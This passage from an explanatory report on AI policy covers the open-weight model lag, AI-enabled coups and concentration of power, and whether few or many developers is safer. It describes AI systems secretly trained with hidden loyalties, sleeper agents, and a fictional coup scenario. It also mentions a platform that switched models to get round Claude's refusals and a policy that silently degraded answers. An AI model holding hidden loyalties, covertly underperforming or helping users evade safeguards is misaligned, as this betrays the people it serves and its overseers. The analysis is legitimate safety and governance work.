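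Estimates of how far open models lag behind also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly four to six months where the test data were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to do well on questions they have seen. An attacker's targets are not public test questions, so the longer estimate may be closer to how long attackers would have to wait for an open model with the same abilities.

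If open-weight developers had matched Mythos Preview in three months, defenders would have had until early July 2026 to prepare, and a lag of six to seven months would have given them until October or early November. These dates are rough because Mythos was an unusually large advance, and open-weight developers might take longer than average to match it. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months. Defenders could also have less time if a competitor released a closed model with weak safeguards.

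How much a delay helps defenders depends on how fast they fix flaws. Suppose an organisation fixes 20% of its remaining flaws each month. After three months it still has about half of the original flaws, and after six and a half months less than a quarter. An organisation that fixes only 5% a month still has 86% after three months and 72% after six and a half. The same delay therefore helps a large software company far more than it helps a hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff.

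Security fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A closed model's head start in finding flaws helps defenders less if a weaker open model can learn about those flaws from the fixes. Unless defenders install fixes sooner after they are published, restricting access will protect them mainly from flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

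### The case for open weights

Users can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to unusual needs and keep them whatever the supplier later decides, benefits that models hosted on a company's servers cannot match. When Fable 5's customers lost access in June 2026 because of a decision in Washington, a hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers would not have been affected.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who use a phone without a signal to diagnose diseased cassava leaves, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with little commercial market. Mozilla has long campaigned for open software, so it naturally picks appealing examples. They are good reasons not to restrict small, specialised models, but they provide little evidence about whether to restrict the most capable ones.

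A better argument for opening frontier models is that it lets more researchers study them. With a copy of the weights, researchers can examine a model's internal workings and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. Anderljung and Hazell, who favour some restrictions, warn that keeping academics away from the best models could seriously weaken society's ability to understand them. However, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. None of the 16 notable releases that Mozilla examined came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Without that account, researchers often cannot trace a dangerous ability to the data behind it, although they can still test what the model does.

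The UK AI Security Institute accepts many of these benefits but calls open weights "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted by The Decoder. The risk is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies once the weights are released.

Supporters of open weights reply that critics should count only the added risk, meaning the harm people could do with the new model that they could not do with existing tools. A model that repeats a dangerous fact from a library book adds little risk. The same test applies to closed models. DIGIT reports that after the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic said several other models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a family of open-weight models. If that is right, bypassing Fable's safeguards added little danger, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so.

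The test helps prevent exaggerated fears, but it can mislead when developers apply it to one release at a time, because the existing tools in the comparison include models that passed the same test a few months earlier. If each of ten models makes an attacker only 10% more effective than the last, each looks nearly harmless, yet together they make the attacker about 2.6 times as effective. A fairer measure is how much sooner an open release gives attackers a capability, and whether defenders can use that time.

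### Preparing during the delay

Restrictions on a model are temporary because the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year or less. Once people can run a model with a given capability on a home computer, no company can refuse their requests to use it. Restriction is therefore most useful if people use the delay to make the capability less dangerous.

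Society has adapted to earlier kinds of misuse in this way, with measures that did not require restricting language models. Researchers at Microsoft and Google estimated that people would see about 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it. American law generally limits a cardholder's losses from credit card fraud to $50, which gives banks a reason to pay for better security. After the student's experiment with machine-written comments in Idaho, the American government added tests to its portal for federal consultations to block automated submissions.

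For software, preparation means fixing flaws, delivering updates faster and rewriting old code in languages that prevent whole classes of error. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security, provided as credits for its own models, is meant to support such work. Organisations outside the trusted programmes can do much of this work without using Mythos, but they may not realise how urgent it is if they cannot see what the restricted model can do to their systems. A developer that withholds a model should therefore publish as much as it can about the danger.

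Preparing for biological misuse in the time a restriction provides is harder. DNA suppliers could probably tighten their checks on customers within six months, but improving ventilation in a country's schools and hospitals, or building the capacity to make vaccines quickly, takes years. A restriction would have to last much longer than the present open-weight gap to give a country time for that work. Controls on materials and training data are therefore more valuable in biology than in cybersecurity, because they can still work after a capable model is available to everyone.

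## Why might concentrating AI in few hands be dangerous?

When a company or government keeps a powerful AI model from the public, the people in charge still have it. They might use it to take or keep power without needing anyone else's consent. The concern is mostly about AI more capable than today's, but decisions made now will affect who controls it.

### The argument

In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. They commanded the army and the KGB, at least on paper, and sent tanks into Moscow. But an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Every ruler needs soldiers, tax collectors, engineers and clerks, and any of them can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or warn somebody. AI might end that dependence. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

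1. AI may become able to do the work for which rulers now depend on other people, including fighting, administration and research.
2. A few company leaders or officials may control the most capable AI.
3. Existing checks on power may then fail. They depend on people who can refuse orders, on rivals with similar abilities, and on courts, legislatures and journalists who can find out what is happening in time to act.
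4. Therefore, a small group could take over a country and rule it without its people's support.

Concentrated control of AI can be dangerous even if the AI obeys the people who control it. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) compares this danger with the better-known fear of an AI takeover, in which superhuman AI seizes power to pursue its own goals. In an AI-enabled coup, the AI seizes power for the small group that controls it. Alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would help prevent an AI takeover but would not help stop developers from using AI to seize power.

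### Early versions

OpenAI's founders had a similar concern when they set it up as a non-profit in December 2015. They wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and that as many people as possible should share in it. In an interview that month, its co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, argued that the best defence against misuse was for many people to have AI, so that no person or small group would have far more power than everyone else. OpenAI now keeps its most capable models on its own servers.

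In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that publishing code and research could make it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI. But he also expected openness to make the race between developers closer, which might leave them less time for safety.

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues raised concentration of power as a side effect of defending against AI misuse, because large technology firms gain data and power by protecting their users. This can happen without anyone seeking to dominate. For example, people choose the email provider with the best spam filter, and that provider becomes harder to do without.

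### How AI could make a coup easier

The early statements included little about how control of AI would turn into control of a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives a detailed account. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and describes three features of such AI that would make coups easier, even in established democracies.

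Institutions might build an AI workforce that is loyal to one leader. Suppose an army replaces soldiers with robots, and the developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. A president could then declare an emergency, have an AI system draft a plausible legal justification, and order the robots to close the legislature. The robots might obey, even though human soldiers might have refused.

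Military leaders have reasons to buy such robots even if nobody is planning a coup. A head of state who formally commands the armed forces can reasonably expect them to obey. Officers may not trust a machine to decide which orders are lawful, and the threat of war may leave little time for debate. In 2025, military AI systems followed instructions, and their human operators were responsible for staying within the law.

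AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A system could appear to serve the ministry that bought it while working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. Researchers have already trained experimental "sleeper agents" that hide their goals until they can act on them, but Forethought considers this kind of deception basic and easy to detect so far.

An executive who wanted to plant a hidden loyalty in an AI model in 2025 would have needed skilled engineers, any of whom could have exposed the plan. If AI systems did the engineering, the executive could tell them to do it instead. Those systems could then build the same loyalty into the next generation of models, which could pass it on again until it reached systems that an army uses. Auditors might miss the loyalty if their AI tools were weaker than the company's, or if they could not see the training data.

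The other danger is that a few people have abilities that nobody else can match. If everyone had AI that could plan a coup, other people's AI could help stop one. But companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release the most dangerous abilities. Within a company, the chief executive might demand a version with no safeguards or monitoring, and automation might leave few other employees who need access.

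Forethought wrote in April 2025 that no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. California's SB 53 has since narrowed this gap by requiring large developers to submit risk summaries to the state for models they use internally.

*The coup that arrived early*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that exclusive access already exists in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for sharing its strongest hacking model with selected defenders. The post accepts that Anthropic's intentions appear genuine, but points out that access can be exclusive without bad intentions. This fairly describes how access becomes concentrated, but it is weak evidence of a coup risk, because the scheme's roughly 200 members, several of which compete with one another, could hardly plot in secret.

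A dictatorship that relied on AI might also last longer than others. Dictators today have to keep their generals and police chiefs content, and regimes often weaken after their rulers die. Forethought suggests that a ruler with enough AI could replace even close allies, and could leave behind systems that pursue the same goals indefinitely. If a coup happened in the country that led the world in AI, the new rulers might be able to dominate other countries too.

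### A coup in five steps

Forethought illustrates the danger with a fictional American programme called Project Prometheus. In 2030 the government puts all frontier AI development, and the computing power for it, under one authority to protect national security. It gives the project's director, Nathan Reeves, very broad powers. From then on, no independent American company has comparable AI to check the project's claims.

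Reeves gradually replaces the project's researchers with AI systems that answer only to the director. This removes the people who might have noticed something wrong and told a member of Congress, though it probably looks like an ordinary gain in efficiency.

As the project nears superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), Reeves starts to fear that Pentagon officials will turn it into a weapon. An AI adviser that only Reeves can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to Reeves, who gives the order. At this stage Reeves may sincerely believe the purpose is to prevent a disaster.

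The military then tests the project's drones, tanks and communication networks. No outside body has the expertise to detect the hidden loyalty, so the military finds nothing wrong and deploys the systems widely.

When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. The generals cannot override the machines, and Reeves becomes head of state.

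Most of these steps could be legal. Congress can create a national project, a director can automate jobs and an army can buy drones. Only the secret loyalty and the final order are clearly criminal, and by then few people can stop them.

The scenario would still fail if a rival company could examine the models, a few researchers stayed on, or the army kept enough soldiers and ordinary weapons to fight back. Forethought replies that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. But those coups worked because other forces did not intervene, and soldiers might be less willing to stand aside for a civilian official with robots than for one of their own generals.

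Forethought also describes coups that do not need a hidden loyalty. Someone with far better hacking abilities than everyone else might take control of an army's autonomous weapons, or a company might secretly build weapons of its own. An elected leader might seize power without weapons by using AI to find weaknesses in the constitution, write propaganda and track opponents.

### Slower routes to the same result

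Power could also become concentrated without a coup. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes how economic change might cause this. Democratic governments are supposed to serve their citizens, but they also have a financial reason to do so, because healthy and educated people produce more and pay more tax. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would largely disappear.

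A LessWrong post also called *Extreme power concentration* explains this in economic terms. Capital would replace labour, and ownership of capital is much more concentrated than the ability to work. Suppose workers receive 60% of a country's income and owners of capital receive 40%. If AI doubles the size of the economy but cuts the workers' share to 20%, workers' total income falls by a third, while the owners' income quadruples.

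Countries that rely on oil revenue are a rough comparison for countries that might come to rely on taxing AI companies. Many oil-funded governments need little from their citizens and give them little say. Norway has stayed democratic, though, probably because its democracy was well established before it found oil. Strong institutions may therefore survive a shift to AI revenue, at least for some time.

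Governments might also come to depend on an AI company for their own decisions. 80,000 Hours imagines a company called Apex AI that wins three of the nine seats on a national AI council and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and its partner 60% of the computing power used for American AI. Economic models that run on Apex's technology predict a collapse if the merger is blocked, and the proposal quietly fails.

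Public understanding could weaken in a similar way. In the same scenario, citizens ask their personal AI advisers about the merger. The merging companies provide these advisers, which argue persuasively that the merger is in the national interest. People can still vote, but they get most of their information from companies with a stake in the result. Elections every few years may also be too slow if AI changes the economy every few months.

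*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a related process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI can do better will lose to one that replaces them. Laws could slow this down, but companies that profit from automation can use some of their profits to lobby against such laws.

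Kulveit and colleagues worry about humanity as a whole losing control, so their argument does not directly support the idea that a small group will gain it. But the same changes would help a small group, because people whose work nobody needs could not resist that group by going on strike.

AI could also spread power more widely. 80,000 Hours suggests that it might make direct democracy easier by combining the preferences of millions of people, and that competition might give ordinary customers better and better models. Feldstein and Joshi (2026) argue in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that AI has become a crucial tool of repression but also helps activists organise and makes official corruption harder to hide. Governments are already using AI for repression, as the surveillance cases in Mali and China show.

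### How likely is it?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, nonplus estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment.

More than half of this risk involves presidents, prime ministers or dictators. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI, and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company. Routes led by company heads alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company's own government would probably notice its growing power and could stop it.

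The 23% figure assumes that superintelligence is developed this century and that alignment is solved, and either assumption might be false. If there were an 80% chance of superintelligence this century and a 50% chance of solving alignment in that case, the overall chance of reaching the outcome in this way would be about 9%.

The numbers also rest almost entirely on judgement. By nonplus's own description, they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Such a model can keep the guesses consistent, but it can't make them more accurate than its inputs.

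Suppose a company leader could take over only if four things happened: the company got far ahead of its rivals, the leader gained sole control of its AI, the government failed to act, and the attempt succeeded. Two careful people could easily disagree about whether each step had a 50% or a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened. At 50% per step, the chance of a takeover would be about 6%, and at 70% it would be about 24%.

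Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, reports a similar spread of opinion at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its members' guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator, assuming that AI itself does not take over, ranged from 2% to 20%. The estimate of 8% for routes led by company heads falls within this range, but agreement among people who share many assumptions only weakly confirms it. The estimates are more useful for comparing routes than for measuring the total risk, and they suggest that most of the danger comes from routes not led by company heads.

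### Could one company overpower a government?

Cotra takes the danger from companies more seriously. In June 2026 she observed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. She argued that a lead of the same length could give a company a much larger advantage in ability once AI does most AI research.

Suppose automated research makes progress ten times as fast. The first company to automate its research would then make as much progress in three months as it used to make in two and a half years. A rival three months behind would speed up too once it automated its own research, but until then it would have nothing comparable.

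Cotra suggests that the police, the army and financial auditors may eventually all need AI to protect the public from other people's AI. If one company's models, such as Claude, were far ahead, only those models could provide this protection, and the public might have to rely on them even for protection against the same models. The company could sell the government AI systems that put the company's orders ahead of the government's. It could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

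Either the company or the government could prevail, depending on which acts first. If officials foresee the company's lead, they can inspect the company, restrict it or take it over. If they already rely on the company's AI when it pulls ahead, they may not be able to tell what the AI is doing, and shutting it down could leave the country undefended. Cotra's argument therefore depends on very fast progress. If AI research sped up only twofold, a three-month lead would amount to six months of ordinary progress, and rivals and officials would have much more time to respond.

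### How concentrated is AI now?

The supply of AI chips is extremely concentrated. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, put Nvidia's share of AI chip sales at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding the results, so a complete monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Nvidia's share alone gives AI chips a score of about 6,900. According to Stead and Hobbs, a single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, also makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

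However, Nvidia does not control a chip after selling it. Who could misuse powerful AI depends more on who owns or operates the chips, and Stead and Hobbs report that three firms have more than two thirds of computing power. Chip suppliers still matter, because a government that controls a few of them can decide who gets to build large data centres.

The cost of frontier models also keeps competitors out. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. If costs kept growing about 3.5-fold a year, as they have since 2020, the largest run would cost more than $40 billion three years later. Investors may well refuse to fund such growth for that long, but if they did, very few companies could pay for the largest runs.

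Wealth is very unequal, but still far from the extreme the argument implies. 80,000 Hours puts the combined wealth of the three richest men at around $1 trillion. It also notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%.

Models are less concentrated than the chips. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but the lead passed among them. By December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public ones. These comparisons leave out models that companies use only internally, which would matter most in a coup.

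### Anthropic and the Department of War

Stead and Hobbs call the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) "a warning shot". The dispute became a public fight over who sets the limits on military AI.

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" clauses in its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeal court's opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

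On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views, had misused a national security law and had avoided the normal process for cancelling a contract.

The courts have disagreed. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that a parallel designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin wrote that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its own model.

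On 25 September an appeal court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Department's exclusion of Claude. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Lin's ruling remained in effect.

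Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that Anthropic has asked all the appeals court's judges to rehear its Pentagon case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks they probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

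Anthropic and the Department can each present themselves as a defence against concentrated power. If Anthropic's restrictions stood, its executives would have a veto over military operations, though neither voters nor Congress chose them. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law. A commander also needs to know before a battle whether a system will work. These are good reasons for the Department to choose another supplier.

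On the other hand, there is little law on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, so "any lawful use" may permit a great deal. A supplier that refuses certain work plays a role like that of the KGB officers in 1991. Anthropic's refusal could not stop the Department from buying AI elsewhere. Dropping a supplier because its product does not suit the army leaves other companies free to refuse, but punishing it for objecting, with a label that threatens its business with other government contractors, might discourage the next supplier from refusing.

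The dispute also shows how slowly courts can act. The 180 days ended at the start of September, about three weeks before the appeal court ruled. Such slowness may be tolerable in a contract dispute, but courts that need six months to rule would do little to stop a coup.

### Reasons for doubt

Armies may be too slow and too physical to seize in this way. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, writes from experience as an American company commander responsible for about $400 million of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. AI agents could have disabled almost none of that equipment, even if they had controlled the internet and the power grid. The American armed forces have more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and their nuclear command systems used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

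Steckler was writing about AI that acts on its own, but the point also applies to a company leader who hopes to hack an army. It matters less for a head of state, who already commands the soldiers and might need only a small automated force to deal with those who refuse orders. It also has little bearing on the slower routes to power, which don't involve an army.

Rulers may also find people harder to replace than the argument assumes. Dictators often appoint loyal but incompetent subordinates, because a brilliant general is also the person best able to overthrow them. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains that AI seems to solve this problem. A ruler could use it to watch officials more closely, for instance by flagging changes in their spending, or to replace them altogether.

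Gunitsky doubts that this will work as well as dictators hope. A ruler who replaced clerks and police with AI would still depend on whoever builds, supplies and repairs it. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) also argues that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. One likely problem is that frightened people hide what they think, which leaves the AI with poor data about who is disloyal. Such problems would matter much less with the superhuman AI that Forethought has in mind, but they could hinder any ruler who tried to automate a government before such AI exists.

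That level of ability may also be a long way off. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but gave the same chance of every occupation being automated only by 2116. A job may survive after a machine can do it, but a gap of 69 years suggests that the answers depend heavily on the questions' wording. If the abilities arrive gradually, legislatures and courts will have more time to adapt. The slower routes to concentrated power require less capable AI, because AI that did only half of all work could still weaken workers' bargaining power considerably.

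Governments can intervene before a company becomes too powerful, as the American government showed in June 2026 when it used export controls to suspend access to two of Anthropic's models. This is a strong reason to doubt that a chief executive could take over the United States. But a commenter on Cotra's essay, writing as Linch, thought it more likely that governments would partly or fully nationalise AI companies, and that the executive branch would then decide what the models are trained to do. Nationalisation would protect the country from the company's leaders by transferring control of their AI to the president.

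## Is it safer to have few AI developers or many?

If only one company or government could build frontier models, the world would have one set of safeguards to get right, but nobody else could match or check the people in charge. Each additional developer reduces their control over the technology but also gives criminals another model to try. Adding developers may therefore reduce misuse by those in control while increasing misuse by users.

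### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten well-meaning companies have each trained a model that can design viruses. Nine decide that publishing the weights would be too dangerous, but the tenth expects the medical benefits to outweigh the harm and publishes. The other companies' caution then protects nobody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone because each member can act alone.

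Their model assumes that everybody wants what is best for the world. An action has a true value V, and each developer's estimate of it is V plus a random error. If the action is harmful, V is negative, and a developer goes ahead by mistake when its error is larger than −V. Let F(−V) be the chance that one developer's error is too small to cause this mistake. With N developers making independent errors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

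1 − F(−V)^N

If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single developer makes the mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer makes it is about 50% with four developers and about 82% with ten. The risk rises because the highest estimate determines what happens, even though the estimates are right on average.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859 to hunt. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

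One remedy is for each developer to demand stronger evidence before acting. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally likely beforehand, a developer should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two developers, and above about 1 when there are four. Developers could also hold a majority vote and accept the result. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, because the decision would no longer fall to whoever was most optimistic. The curse is therefore at least as good an argument for joint decisions as for having fewer developers.

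Joint decisions can also suppress useful dissent. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that such a vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported him. An engineer who discovers that an executive has planted a hidden loyalty in a model may face a similar choice. A rule against releasing dangerous models unilaterally should not stop that engineer from speaking up.

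Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks that existing institutions often contain the problem. A chemist with a promising malaria drug can pass it on despite doubts about side effects, because years of trials will follow. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and thinks future AI falls into all three categories. Publishing a model's weights is an especially clear case, because they can't be recalled if later testing finds a problem.

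### Racing to be first

Competition can make developers less careful even if they all agree about the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

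A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε/n to its chance of winning and then causing a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

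s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity reduces these figures to zero and 60%. Making two rivals less hostile can therefore help as much as merging them.

Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams and maximum enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, whether teams learn only their own capabilities or everyone's. This complicates the case for making developers more open, though openness can also build trust and so reduce enmity.

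Adding teams can reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose each team knows only its own capability, e is 0.5, and capability matters much more than cutting corners (μ = 5). The chance of disaster is then 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The model is mainly about accidents, but a company in a hurry could also neglect its safeguards against misuse. The model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real companies release AI systems repeatedly and can lose customers or face regulators if they are careless. Some employees of these companies still think the pressure is serious. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter organised by employees of frontier companies, drew more than 1,300 signatures (Scott, 2026, *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*). The signatories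 asked the American government to support an international effort to slow frontier development before competition made joint restraint impossible.

### Keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading

People who want to misuse AI can choose the developer with the weakest safeguards. The covert platform for life scientists, for instance, automatically switched to a competitor's model when Claude was likely to refuse. If one developer in ten is careless, refusals by the other nine are mostly an inconvenience to these people, because they can go to the tenth.

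Each developer also has to protect its weights from thieves. Suppose five companies each have an independent 5% chance of having their weights stolen. The chance that at least one does is about 23%, so a single project with a 20% chance of theft, four times that of each company, would still be slightly safer overall.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson consider merging all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people. They expect a single project to have fewer security systems that could fail and better government protection. But it might also be a more tempting target and provoke earlier and more serious attacks, especially from China, and a very large project would have many staff and buildings to secure. They think a merger is more likely to keep the AI's weights from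 criminals than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive after a merger.

### Why more developers might be safer

A developer with several close competitors is less able to keep its best model to itself, because it would lose sales to them. Competition therefore tends to give more people better AI at lower prices, including people who need it for defence. During the Fable 5 suspension, companies that used the model to check their software could at least turn to other developers, whereas they would have had nothing comparable if there had been only one developer.

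Rivals can also expose one another's misconduct. They have the expertise to recognise a hidden loyalty or a missing safeguard, and a commercial reason to look. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that competition can produce a "race to the top", in which companies publish safety research to look more responsible or build safer products because customers want them. This works only if customers can tell which products are safer, but they can rarely see how well a model resists misuse by other people.

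In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski makes a related case for outside scrutiny, writing that "Safety is error correction". The essay describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers when users appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski criticizes the company for assuming the decision was its own to make.

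Konwinski compares AI with medicine and aviation, which became safer because people could openly find and correct mistakes. But accident investigators can find mistakes without building airliners, as long as they have wreckage, records and the right to publish. Scrutiny could therefore bring much of the same benefit with few AI developers, provided that outsiders had enough access to their models. That access is harder to guarantee with only one developer, which can refuse without fearing that a rival will look better by agreeing.

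### A toy model

A toy model can show how the two risks pull against each other. The numbers here are invented. Suppose each of n developers independently has a chance p of enabling a catastrophe by its users. The chance of at least one such catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophic abuse by those in control is q/n, because each additional rival makes it harder for anyone to dominate. Adding the two gives

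1 − (1 − p)^n + q/n

The table uses q = 20% and two values of p.

| Developers | Risk from users (p = 2%) | Risk from those in control | Sum (p = 2%) | Sum if p = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 20.0% | 22.0% | 20.2% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 6.7% | 12.5% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 4.0% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 2.0% | 20.3% | 4.0% |
| 30 | 45.5% | 0.7% | 46.1% | 6.5% |

With p = 2%, three developers are safer than one or ten. When p is small, the risk from users is roughly n × p, and the sum n × p + q/n is lowest when n is the square root of q/p, which is about 3.2 for p = 2% and 10 for p = 0.2%. Better safeguards therefore reduce misuse directly and also make it safer to have more developers, which reduces the risk from those in control.

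Nobody knows p or q, so the model cannot determine how many developers the real world should have. Estimates of p could easily differ 200-fold, as the outbreak forecasts did, and dividing p by 200 would raise the best number of developers from about three to about 45. The sum also weights the two kinds of catastrophe equally, so somebody who thinks a permanent dictatorship is worse than an epidemic should give q more weight and prefer more developers.

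### What the toy model leaves out

If a single developer publishes a frontier model's weights, people who want to misuse AI can use that model, no matter how many other developers keep theirs closed. Since open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, merging the American closed developers would do little to limit misuse by users unless governments also restricted open-weight developers, most importantly those in China. Open weights may also reduce the risk from those who control AI, but only for people with enough computing power to run the models on a useful scale.

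Developers' failures are also linked. Companies train similar models with similar methods, so a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may defeat several. If all ten developers in the table always failed together, the risk from their users would be 2% instead of 18.3%. Racing would raise the risk, because each developer would become less careful as the number of developers grew. If ten developers raced so hard that p doubled to 4%, the risk from users would be about 34%.

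The term q/n assumes that a government cannot take control of all the companies. But a head of government, the main danger in nonplus's estimates, may be able to command several companies as easily as one. Suppose 12 points of the 20% risk come from governments and do not depend on the number of developers, while the other eight come from company leaders and fall as 8%/n. With p = 2%, the total risk is then lowest with two developers, at about 20%, only slightly below the 22% for one.

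Rivals can also collude, for example by agreeing to keep their best models from the public or by jointly supporting a politician who protects them. And if one company pulls ahead in the way Cotra fears, the others may not offer real competition. With ten developers and one far in front, misusers could have ten developers' models to try, while nobody could check the leader. In the toy model, the 18.3% risk from users of ten developers would then be added to the full 20% risk from those in control.

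Finally, each new developer brings new leaders, any of whom might try to seize power. The toy model assumes that the checks their companies provide outweigh this risk. That seems reasonable for the second or third serious competitor, but less so for the thirtieth.

### Proposals for a single project

Some American officials have compared AI with the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Neither phrase necessarily means a single developer, and the commission also wanted to fund several companies through long contracts.

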